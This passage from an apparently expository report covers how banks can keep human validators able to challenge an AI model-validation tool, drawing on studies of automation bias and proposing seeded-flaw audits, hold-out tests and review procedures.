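In validation, the loss of skill would probably begin with replication. Validators have little reason to rebuild a scorecard by hand if a tool can do it and compare the results within minutes, and the tool's comparison may well be more thorough than theirs. But someone who rebuilds a model also learns details of how it works, such as which bin a borrower at exactly 80% utilisation should fall into. Validators who gave up replicating by hand would lose both practice and a source of information independent of the tool.

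Junior validators would be affected most, because they have not yet learned the work. The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. Some of them did few examinations in that last phase, and after adjustment their detection rate was almost the same as before they had AI. Using AI had helped them find more polyps without measurably improving their ability to find them unaided. A junior validator's good record with a tool would therefore be poor evidence of what they could find without it.

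Banks might also hire fewer juniors. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, between October 2022 and September 2025. It adds that this does not show a collapse of expertise across whole professions. The figure is also not specific to validation teams. But if a bank stopped training juniors, it would eventually run short of senior validators who had ever reviewed a model by hand.

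A bank might not notice the decline while the tool was working. In the earlier example, validators caught 60 of 100 flawed models unaided and 80 with the AI, including 20% of the flaws that the AI missed. If both the 60% and 20% detection rates fell by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in the Polish study, validators would still catch about 79 flawed models with the AI but only 48 without it.

The bank could then easily overestimate the tool's value. If it compared aided and unaided reviews after the decline, the tool would appear to help catch 31 more flaws, although the bank catches only 19 more than before it had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same concern about randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, because the doctors working without AI may already have become worse at the procedure.

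As their skill declined, validators would probably disagree with the tool less often. Someone who has not rebuilt a model for two years may hesitate to contradict software that has just done so. If they did object, they would have less evidence of their own to show the developers and might withdraw the finding. They would then have fewer chances to learn where the tool goes wrong. The bank could mistake validators' growing agreement with the tool for an improvement in the tool.

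This sequence is an inference from other professions, and the opposite could happen. Validators who no longer spend days on replication could become better at questioning a model's design or noticing a missing district breakdown. If the tool is weak at those tasks, the validators' residual detection rate would rise. The outcome depends largely on whether finding what the tool misses takes the same skills as the work it has taken over. Noticing missing evidence may not require those skills, but finding subtle coding errors probably does, and validators would need some practice without AI to keep them.

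### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even a bank that recorded every disagreement would struggle to tell which ones were right. This problem, called selective labels, arises when people see outcomes only for the cases they approve. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Costello and colleagues note that most loan data have this gap, which makes it hard to count the good borrowers lenders turned away.

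Selective labels would distort a bank's view of its validators too. Suppose that in one year they reject 30 models the tool would have approved, and approve 10 it would have rejected. Two of the 10 approved models later fail in use. Developers repair the 30 rejected models, so the bank never learns what the original versions would have cost. Its records include two bad overrides and 30 delayed projects, but none of the losses the validators prevented. A manager who judged overrides by this record would probably discourage them, even if most were correct.

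A bank could partly fill the gap by running a rejected scorecard in the background and comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did. But it would see repayments only from people it had lent to. If the rejected scorecard would have accepted someone the bank declined, such as the borrower at 90% of their limit, nobody would know whether that person would have repaid.

Changes over time would be hard to interpret as well. A drop in findings after a bank introduced a tool might mean that validators were checking less. It might also mean that developers had begun using AI to remove flaws before submission, or that the number of models had grown faster than the team. The Polish study has the same weakness, because the workload rose just as AI was introduced.

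No validation team appears to have published data on how often it overrides a tool's recommendations or how often those overrides are correct. The override rate alone would be of limited use because it combines good and bad disagreements. In a later version of the hotline study with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) examine "corrective overrides", or whether people override a tool more often when it is wrong. They could study this only because the county disclosed the fault and the correct scores could be reconstructed. A bank that kept its validation tool's inputs and outputs could do the same if it later found a fault in the tool.

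## Working arrangements meant to preserve disagreement

A bank has to decide how validators will work with an AI tool long before it has useful records of their overrides. It can change what validators see and when, ask someone else to object, or change what it rewards. Researchers have tried many of these arrangements, mostly on doctors and online workers, and some that sound sensible did little good.

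### Judging before seeing the verdict

In a judge-first order, validators review the scorecard and record a verdict with reasons before the software shows them the tool's recommendation. They may then change the verdict, but the first version stays on file. This should weaken anchoring, because a validator who has already written a finding about segment B can compare it with the tool's assessment that calibration is acceptable.

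*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested this step and two similar ones on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once named the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those with one of the extra steps and 49% for those without AI.

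Forced thinking therefore undid a little under half of the damage. It made no significant difference across all the questions together, including those the AI got right. It also didn't matter which of the three steps participants had, so a pause may work as well as a written answer, at least on a task that takes less than a minute.

Specialists responded more weakly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw the flags from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On the findings with the clearest answers, the judge-first group was right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%). These gaps could easily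 be due to chance. At face value, they imply that judging first raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. A bank might still prefer it at a lower error rate, because missed flaws harm the bank more than unfounded findings do.

The radiologists who judged first also hardly used the AI, even though it was more accurate than they were overall. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of the judgements on which they had disagreed with it. Validators who behaved this way would resist wrong approvals but also dismiss many correct flags.

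Doctors in a later trial were more willing to change their minds. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports on 70 clinicians who diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Answers without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order better protects against a bad recommendation.

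The study did reveal a problem with having clinicians answer first. They pasted their answers into the system, which often repeated them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A validator may likewise mistake a repetition of their own view for a second opinion, so a bank should have the tool write its recommendation before the validator starts and keep it hidden until the validator has reached a conclusion.

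Bad advice can mislead people even when they make their own judgement first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave an answer before they saw the AI's, yet wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points. Some people also become more confident without re-examining the case. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that trainee radiologists who changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output mostly did so because they trusted it more than their own first judgement.

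The order added no measurable time for the radiologists, and about a minute for Everett's clinicians on cases that took ten or eleven. But in validation, a first verdict means little unless the validator has already done most of the review, and by then the tool has saved them much less work. A bank could settle for a shorter preliminary review, but busy validators might then write "approve, subject to further checks" every time. The form should at least let them record, before they see the recommendation, that they don't have enough evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded.

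A lighter alternative is to make validators answer a question about the recommendation before they sign. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses two questions that would suit validation: what the AI assumed at a particular step, and what would happen if the most important step failed. A validator asked what the tool had assumed about calibration might trace the claim to the developers' note.

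The evidence on steps that force people to think is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists forced thinking among the measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking. Validators probably enjoy it more than most people do, though perhaps not after reviewing many scorecards in one quarter.

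### Evidence, verdicts and explanations

A bank could remove the machine's recommendation instead of delaying it, and give validators only the test results and the relevant passages from the file. Validators would still save time running tests and searching the file, but they would have no recommendation to defer to.

The best test of this is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which online workers judged whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. Separate groups saw different parts of another AI's fact-check. The study concentrated on 280 sentences where the fact-checking AI was unsure and was right only 60.5% of the time. When its verdict was correct, raters who saw its search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0%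 and 61.5%, and the difference was not significant.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters, even though the display warned them that the output could be misleading.

As the pool of raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence alone then no longer made a significant difference, and a display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy. Validators are far more practised at validation than the raters were at checking facts, so evidence alone may save them time without making them more accurate. The harm from verdicts probably matters more to a bank.

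That result seems to conflict with the trial on default judgments, but each verdict in that trial covered one legal requirement, which a student could usually confirm on the page. The DeepMind experiment used sentences for which the AI's confidence was low. It is therefore much safer to show validators a verdict on whether the deployed weights match the specification than a verdict on the whole scorecard.

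*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar loss with other kinds of help. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI had behaved safely or honestly. On questions that one AI model got wrong, the majority answer of unaided raters was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% when raters saw three possible answers from that model, with reasons and in random order. With a second method, in which another model split each task into parts and filled in most of the answers, the figure dropped from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the gap.

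Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first method and to 64.5% with the second, because raters' gains on the questions the models got right roughly offset their losses on the others. Offering alternative answers gave raters little protection. When the model's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one set of questions and 16% in another.

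Explanations may not help validators judge a verdict. The participants in the meal experiment who caught only 8% of the AI's errors saw an explanation every time. According to *AI Watchdog*, a set of five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An explanation of the wrong weight in the scorecard would meet that condition, but an explanation of why the scorecard's design suits its purpose probably would not.

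Removing the verdict takes little work, since the tool already has the test results. The main weakness is that the tool still determines what validators see, and it will not show the missing district breakdown. Validators could also paste the file into another AI system and ask for a verdict, so a bank that withheld the tool's recommendation would have to restrict or log such use.

### A second validator who works blind

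A bank could have a second validator review the same submission without seeing the recommendation or the first validator's findings, so that the tool can't sway the second review. The two validators would then compare their findings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the measures with positive effects, although the studies it reviews did not involve bank models.

The second validator would also probably make different mistakes from the AI. In Shi's study, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models. But a reviewer whose errors are less like the AI's can still catch fewer of the flaws it misses. Suppose the AI misses 20% of flaws and an unaided validator misses 40%. With a correlation of 0.41, the formula for shared errors implies that both miss about 16%, so the validator catches only 4 of every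 20 flaws that the AI misses. A second AI that also misses 20% of flaws, with errors correlated at 0.60, would catch about 6 of the 20. Its mistakes are more similar to the first AI's, but it catches more because it makes fewer mistakes than the validator. These correlations come from other tasks, so the comparison is only an illustration.

The bigger obstacle is that a full blind review takes another 40 hours of a specialist's time. Blindness is also hard to maintain in a small team, where people talk and everyone knows that the tool approves most models. Each validator may also check less carefully, expecting the other to catch any mistake. A shorter version would limit the blind review to what the tool does badly. An experienced colleague could spend half a day looking only for what is missing from the scorecard's documentation, and might well notice the lack of a district breakdown.

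### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is someone the bank assigns to argue against the prevailing view. At the meeting to decide whether to approve the scorecard, one validator would have to make the best case for rejecting it. Colleagues wouldn't resent that validator for objecting, since they would all know it was the validator's job.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) draws on literature that distinguishes this kind of contrived dissent from genuine dissent. A sincere dissenter has usually found a problem and will defend the objection under questioning, while colleagues can discount a devil's advocate because they know the advocate would have opposed any model. But a bank can appoint a devil's advocate for every important model, and it can't count on having a sincere dissenter. JPMorgan's reviewers sincerely doubted the spreadsheets and approved the model anyway. A devil's advocate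 would have helped them only if someone with authority had been required to answer the argument.

An AI system could play devil's advocate more cheaply than a person. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs an AI to do this in discussions about job applicants. The AI is told to identify the group's current favourite, pick a strong rival and argue for that rival from the facts, without inventing any. In validation, if the tool recommended approving the scorecard, the AI could use evidence from the file to argue for rejection.

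People who have worked with an AI that raises objections in group discussions report both relief and fatigue. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another participant thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy. These comments describe how the discussions felt and don't show whether the groups made better decisions.

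The system in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) lets a member with little power send an objection privately to an AI, which works it into its own argument and keeps the sender anonymous. A junior validator who is afraid to contradict a senior colleague might welcome this. But the committee could not question the person who found the problem, and the validator would gain none of the standing that effective challenge requires.

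The DeepMind experiment tested a version of AI counter-argument by showing some raters two fact-checks of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but no better when it was right. The researchers suggest that these raters may have ignored the arguments. A bank that set up the same kind of debate might remove both the harm and the benefit of a recommendation, and its validators would have more to read.

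An AI told to find a case for rejecting each model will nearly always produce one, and validators who have read many weak cases may start to skim them. The instructions should therefore allow the AI to report that it found no serious objection.

### A second AI reviewer

A second AI, preferably from another developer, could review the submission or the first tool's recommendation and warn the validator about doubtful points. The extra review would cost very little.

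One trial supports the idea. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating derived from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show how much the traffic light and the note each contributed. Other AI models may also spot deliberate errors more easily than errors that AI models share.

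A second AI can defer to the first tool, as a person might. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked AI models to find security weaknesses in short pieces of code. They gave the models notes from a conventional code-checking program, after falsifying some of them. A false assurance described a safety check as present when it was missing, and a false alarm described one as missing when it was present.

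The false assurances did far more harm than the false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real weaknesses by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model set-ups. One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, even though it could identify most of both as false. When the researchers asked it to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to search for the missing check, whereas an assurance can lead it to stop searching.

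An approval recommendation consists largely of assurances. If the first tool reports that the scorecard's calibration is acceptable, a second AI that reads the report may repeat the claim without opening the table for segment B. Hiding the first tool's report would not be enough, because the developers' note contains the same assurance. The second AI should first review the data, the code and the specification without seeing anyone else's conclusions.

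Telling the AI to be sceptical does not work reliably. Liu and Gao's best instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 18 points in a first test, but the gain on new code was much smaller and not significant. Checking each claim in a separate step and then showing the model which ones had failed worked better, raising accuracy from 54% to 66% in a test planned in advance. A second model improved by 6 points, which could be due to chance. Asking the model to commit to a verdict before it saw the notes did little against false assurances.

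The study concerned AI models and program code, so it can't show that validators treat assurances in the same way, but it applies fairly directly to an AI reviewer. A bank should split the recommendation into separate claims, have the second AI check each one against the file, and show the validator any that fail. This roughly doubles the number of AI calls, which costs little compared with a validator's time. It won't catch problems that no claim mentions.

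### Accountability, paperwork and time

Even with good evidence and a second opinion, validators may find it easier to agree with the machine's recommendation. One response is to hold them personally accountable for the accuracy of their verdicts, so that carelessness has consequences for them. In a study of airline pilots, however, telling them they would be accountable made no significant difference.

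A more recent trial with doctors had a similar result. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu had 96 physicians diagnose ten written cases, see advice from GPT-5.2 and decide whether to change their answers. Physicians told they bore full responsibility were right 60% of the time, against 59% in a control group that read no such statement. Those told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 50% of the time. That drop could be due to chance, but their confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well.

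A fourth group, which received reminders of responsibility when a physician and the AI disagreed, scored 72%. These physicians changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may have gained by accepting good advice as well as by resisting bad advice. The group with equal responsibility also changed more diagnoses but did not gain, which suggests the reminders helped physicians choose which advice to take. With only 24 physicians in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

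A bank could copy the reminders at almost no cost. When the validator's verdict on segment B differed from the tool's, the software would remind the validator that they were responsible for resolving the difference and prompt them for the evidence. But no reminder would appear when the validator and the tool had both missed the same flaw, and validators might stop reading a message they saw every week. Holding validators more accountable may also lead those who fear blame to raise trivial findings to protect themselves.

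Paperwork gives validators a more immediate reason to agree. The experiment on emissions figures suggested that people accept more of an AI's suggestions when rejecting one takes extra work. A bank could ask for the same amount of writing either way. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students give a brief written reason for accepting or rejecting each of an AI's suggestions on their writing. A validator would similarly write a few sentences on what they had examined, whether they approved the scorecard's calibration or objected to it.

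Even if approvals and objections require the same paperwork, objecting is more tiring because it starts an argument with the developers. Validators could also copy their reasons for approval from the recommendation or have an AI write them. Copying would be harder if validators also had to report something the recommendation doesn't contain, such as the result of one test they chose themselves. The form should be short because the extra writing takes time even when a model is sound.

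Validators may need protected time for their reviews. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists gave an AI's estimates about as much weight as their own first assessments, and anchored more strongly on the AI under time pressure. A bank could set a minimum number of review hours for each class of model and forbid the business to shorten them. That would slow some launches, and it would fail if managers kept the official minimum but added models to the queue. Although a thirty-second wait helped people who had nothing to do but look at a meal, a simple waiting period would be less effective than minimum hours for validators, who would spend a two-day wait working on another file.

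Finally, dissent has to reach the committee that approves the scorecard. The committee could receive the validator's first verdict, the tool's recommendation, the final verdict and the reasons for any change. JPMorgan's case shows the need for this. Its reviewers knew that the spreadsheets were error-prone, but nobody checked whether the office had replaced them as promised. A committee that had seen the objection in writing could have made its approval expire if the spreadsheets weren't replaced on time.

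This route takes up committee time, and it will fail if the committee receives every small disagreement. It could also distort the first verdicts, because validators who expect awkward questions about each change of mind might try to guess what the tool will recommend and write that down first. The committee would do better to ask about the evidence than about who was right.

### The scorecard under a combined procedure

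The arrangements with the most support are an early judgement by the validator, evidence that validators can check quickly, and a separate check of the tool's claims. None of these trials tested all three together, so the procedure below is a proposal. It adds equal paperwork for approving and objecting, and a route to the committee, because the first three arrangements don't make objecting easier.

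1. The tool runs its tests and writes a recommendation, which the software seals. A second AI checks each claim in it against the data and the code.
2. Before opening the test results, the validator lists the evidence that a file like this one should contain.
3. The validator reviews the file and the test results, without the tool's opinion, and records a preliminary verdict. "Not enough evidence" is one of the options.
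4. The software reveals the recommendation and any claims that failed the second AI's check. For each difference, the validator writes a short reason for keeping or changing their position.
5. The committee receives both verdicts, with the reasons for any important disagreement.

Suppose the file contains several of the planted flaws, and the tool recommends approval. The wrong weight is the easiest flaw to find because the results show +0.7 next to −0.4. The validator would probably raise it under any arrangement that displayed the two numbers together.

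The order of review matters more for Segment B. The validator sees 45 defaults against an expected 20 and writes a draft finding before reading the recommendation's claim that calibration is acceptable. By the time the recommendation appears, the second AI has marked that claim as contradicted by the data. The validator could still attribute the excess to a bad year, but would have to record that explanation and support it, for example by showing that other segments also had more defaults than expected.

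If the tool tested values on the boundary, the table will show the understated PD for the borrower at exactly 80% utilisation. If it didn't, an experienced validator may have listed boundary cases in step 2 and would then notice that nobody tested them.

Noticing that the district breakdown is missing depends almost entirely on that list. The recommendation contains no claim about the breakdown, so the second AI has nothing to check, and the validator and the tool may both rate the file as complete. The list is also the least tested part of the procedure. It will work only if validators know what such a study should contain, which is one reason to worry about the loss of skill among people who rarely review files by hand.

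The procedure should also help when a validator mistakes a harmless difference in encoding for a defect, because the tool's test results may show that both versions give every borrower the same score. The veterinary radiologists rarely changed an answer once they had recorded it, so validators have to write the reply in step 4 whether they keep or change their verdict.

### Matching the effort to the model

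If about 95% of the tool's approvals are right, most of the extra work these arrangements require will only confirm them, and validators may come to treat disagreement as a formality. The procedure doesn't require anyone to disagree, and a validator who judges first and then agrees still gives the bank a second judgement, but for many models that judgement isn't worth the time it takes.

An extra measure pays for itself when

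cost < share of approvals that are wrong × extra share of those caught × loss from a missed flaw

In the earlier example, the AI approves 420 models, 20 of them flawed, and validators who see the recommendation first catch 4 of the 20. Suppose a preliminary verdict takes 4 extra hours per model and raises the number caught to 6, leaving 14 flawed models among 414 approvals. Suppose a blind second review then takes 40 hours and catches a fifth of those 14. The catch rates and the 4 hours are invented, but they illustrate how much the value of each step depends on the loss from approving a flawed model.

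| Loss from a missed flaw | Average saving from a preliminary verdict (cost 4 hours) | Average saving from a blind second review (cost 40 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 4,000 hours | 19 hours | 27 hours |
| 40,000 hours | 190 hours | 270 hours |

The objection is correct for the least important models, where neither measure is worthwhile. The preliminary verdict is worthwhile if a missed flaw would cost the bank more than the value of about 840 hours of work, and the blind review if it would cost more than the value of about 5,900. The loss from a flaw in a scorecard used for most of a bank's consumer lending could easily exceed both thresholds, while the loss from a flaw in a model that ranks customers for a mailing might exceed neither.

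A bank could therefore require three low-effort measures for every model: evidence linked to each claim, a check by a second AI, and a short written reason for the verdict. For models of ordinary importance, validators would also have protected time and record their own judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation. For the few models that could do serious damage, the bank would add a blind second review, or at least a blind search for missing evidence, and send disagreements to the committee.

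The thresholds rise as the tool improves. If the AI caught 99 of the 100 flawed models, only one approval in 401 would be wrong, and a preliminary verdict with the same effect would be worthwhile only when a missed flaw lost the bank more than about 16,000 hours. The objection would then apply to many more models, but the bank would first have to establish the tool's error rate on the bank's own submissions.

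The bank also has to rate each model's importance correctly. If the tool that recommends approval also rates importance, mistakenly rating a model as minor could remove most of the checks that would catch a mistaken recommendation. A model's importance can change after approval, for instance when a bank extends a scorecard from a small pilot to its whole credit card business. Ten minor models that share the same faulty code can lose the bank as much money as one major model, so the bank should rate shared code by the total lending that depends on it.

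## How a bank can test whether challenge survives

A bank that adopts any of these arrangements will want to know whether its validators still challenge the tool. The easiest figure to collect is how often they agree with the recommendation, but the bank can't tell from that figure alone.

### Same agreement rate, opposite quality

In the earlier example of a bank with 500 submissions, the AI is right about 480 and wrongly recommends approving the other 20, which are flawed models. Suppose two teams of validators each review all 500, and each agrees with the AI 480 times, or 96% of the time.

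| | AI right (480 models) | AI wrong (20 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Team A agrees | 476 | 4 |
| Team A disagrees | 4 | 16 |
| Team B agrees | 464 | 16 |
| Team B disagrees | 16 | 4 |

Team A catches 80% of the flaws the AI missed and is right in most of its objections, while Team B catches 20% and is wrong in most of its objections. A bank that followed the FSB's advice to look for rubber-stamping would not single out either team, because both disagree with the AI equally often. To fill in the table, the bank has to know which recommendations were wrong, and it seldom knows this in ordinary work.

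Even a complete table doesn't show why Team B agreed with 16 wrong approvals, since its validators might have missed some of those flaws anyway. Having validators record a verdict before they see the AI's recommendation helps show whether it changed their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that compares people's first and final answers. A validator who finds the flaw but drops the finding after reading the approval has relied too much on the AI, while one who keeps it has rightly relied on their own judgement. When the AI's advice is correct, the scheme also counts validators who wrongly stick to a bad first verdict.

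If validators don't record a verdict before seeing the AI's recommendation, the bank needs a comparison group who work without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) infers how often people accept wrong advice by dividing the change in their decisions by the largest change the advice could have caused. If unaided validators catch 50% of the flaws the AI misses, and validators with the recommendation catch 20%, the catch rate has fallen 30 percentage points out of a possible 50, so the inferred acceptance rate is 60%.

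A bank should also count objections to sound models, because a fall in detection can have two causes. Validators may have become worse at telling flawed models from sound ones, or they may want more evidence before they object. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of flawed models that validators object to, F is the share of sound models they object to, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a team objects to 60% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.53 and a threshold of 0.51. A year after the bank introduces the tool, the team objects to 40% of flawed models and 3.7% of sound ones. Its sensitivity is still 1.53, but its threshold has doubled to 1.02. More training would probably do little for this team, because its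 validators can still recognise a flawed model, but making it less work to object might help more.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a shift of this kind among 290 online participants, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without AI help. But those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme, while those who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as the unaided group. The word task is very different from model validation, but the result is another reason for a bank not to rely on accuracy alone.

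### Seeded flaws in airports and crime laboratories

The most direct way to learn which recommendations are wrong is to plant the errors. Leigh Coney, a consultant at WorkWise Solutions, described this method in a paper that American Banker reported on. Companies would periodically insert errors into AI output, track whether reviewers caught them and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney would also have reviewers state their confidence before and after checking, because high confidence with low accuracy indicates complacency. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure human review is meaningful. Neither source reports results from trying these ideas.

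Airports have done something similar for years. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it and gives feedback. At many airports subject to EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, reported that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted images.

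That figure may overstate the screeners' performance, because some of the images look fake. When 51 of the airport's screeners rated a sample, they judged 34% to contain a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners could learn to look for obvious fakes instead of weapons. A validator could likewise learn that a scorecard with an oddly tidy file is probably a test.

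A crime laboratory in Houston is a closer precedent, since its analysts examine evidence and report a conclusion. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality unit creates fake cases with known answers and submits them through the ordinary police channels. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases and recognised 51 as tests. They recognised some by the neat handwriting on a form, and one examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection.

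The laboratory counted all 901 as satisfactory, but that depended on how it defined success. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the laboratory then added a third check. The quality unit also made mistakes, such as contaminating a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs. A bank should therefore decide in advance what counts as finding a flaw, and check its own file before marking an unexpected answer as wrong.

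### Planting a flaw in a scorecard

In a bank, internal audit could run the test, because its staff are independent of both developers and validators.

1. An auditor copies a real submission and plants a flaw in the copy. Two specialists who will not review the file confirm that the flaw matters and that a competent validator could find it.
2. The auditor runs the AI tool on the copy. If the tool flags the flaw, the file will test whether validators uphold a correct flag. If it recommends approval, the file will test the residual detection rate.
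3. The file enters the ordinary queue under the name of a developer who has agreed to answer questions about it.
4. The auditor compares the finished report with the agreed definition of success, and records separately whether the validator raised a finding, mentioned a doubt or missed the flaw.
5. The auditor tells the validator about the test, withdraws the file and adds the result to the team's figures.

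The wrong weight of +0.7 would be a poor test of residual detection because most tools would flag it. A missing district breakdown would work better. The auditor could instead falsify the recommendation, as the researchers did with EduPanel's scores, but validators might notice that its reasoning differed from the tool's usual reasoning.

Seeding changes validators' behaviour as well as measuring it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched screens of letters for a rare target. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added known targets and gave feedback on them. The improvement was mainly for targets that resembled the added ones. If auditors always planted calibration errors, validators might get better at spotting those but no better at noticing missing studies, so the flaws need to vary. Seeding also makes flaws more common. Adding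 25 seeded files to the 420 models that the AI approves in the example would raise the flawed share from 4.8% to about 10%. The measured detection rate would then apply only while the bank kept seeding.

### Secrecy, fairness and containment

Validators should know that the bank plants flaws but not which files contain them. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently when they know a case is a test, which can inflate their accuracy. In Houston, the case-management system hides the tests from everyone outside the quality unit. Analysts who correctly identify a test receive a gift card, and those who wrongly report a real case as a test pay $1. The reward helps the unit improve its fake cases, although Hundl and colleagues say it also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. A bank that copies the reward should pay it only after the validator has finished the review,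 or validators might spend their time hunting for tests.

Individual results should not affect anyone's pay or promotion. A validator might meet only two seeded flaws a year, and one who catches 60% of such flaws would still miss both 16% of the time. Airports can judge individual screeners because each sees many projected images. A bank can report results for the team, as Coney suggests, and use each missed flaw for training. It should also count hours spent on seeded files as ordinary work, so that tests don't put validators behind on their real reviews.

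The greatest danger is that the bank puts a seeded scorecard into use and lends to people it meant to turn away. The auditor should therefore plant flaws only in a copy with its own identifier, and at least two people should keep the list of copies. The software that releases models should block any file on that list, even if it has every approval. The auditor should reveal the test before the report reaches the committee. Houston's analysts similarly compare unknown DNA profiles with an internal database of staff and purchased samples, which keeps test profiles out of the national database.

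Because the copy comes from a real submission, the validator may find a flaw that nobody planted. The auditor must pass that finding on to the people reviewing the real model.

### A random hold-out

A bank can run a hold-out test without deceiving its validators. After a model arrives, the bank randomly decides whether the validator will see the AI's recommendation before signing a conclusion. The tool runs in every case, but for held-out models the bank withholds the recommendation until the validator has signed. The bank then reveals it and resolves any disagreement before the model goes into use, so held-out models still benefit from the AI.

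The draw must be random because managers would otherwise tend to hold out the simple models, or those with no deadline. The bank could draw separately within each importance class so that both groups contain similar shares of major models. Validators should receive the same types of automated test results for both groups, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the recommendation.

A hold-out tests validators on real models with real flaws and gives them regular practice at judging without the AI's verdict. But nobody knows how many flaws both the validator and the tool missed. A bank could have specialists re-examine a random sample from each group in much greater depth, but at 40 hours or more per model, it could do this for only a few. Because validators' unaided skill may decline, the bank should start the hold-out when it introduces the tool and keep the first year's results as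 a baseline.

The two tests work best together. The auditor can place the same seeded flaws in both groups and compare how often validators catch them with and without the recommendation.

### How many flaws a bank needs

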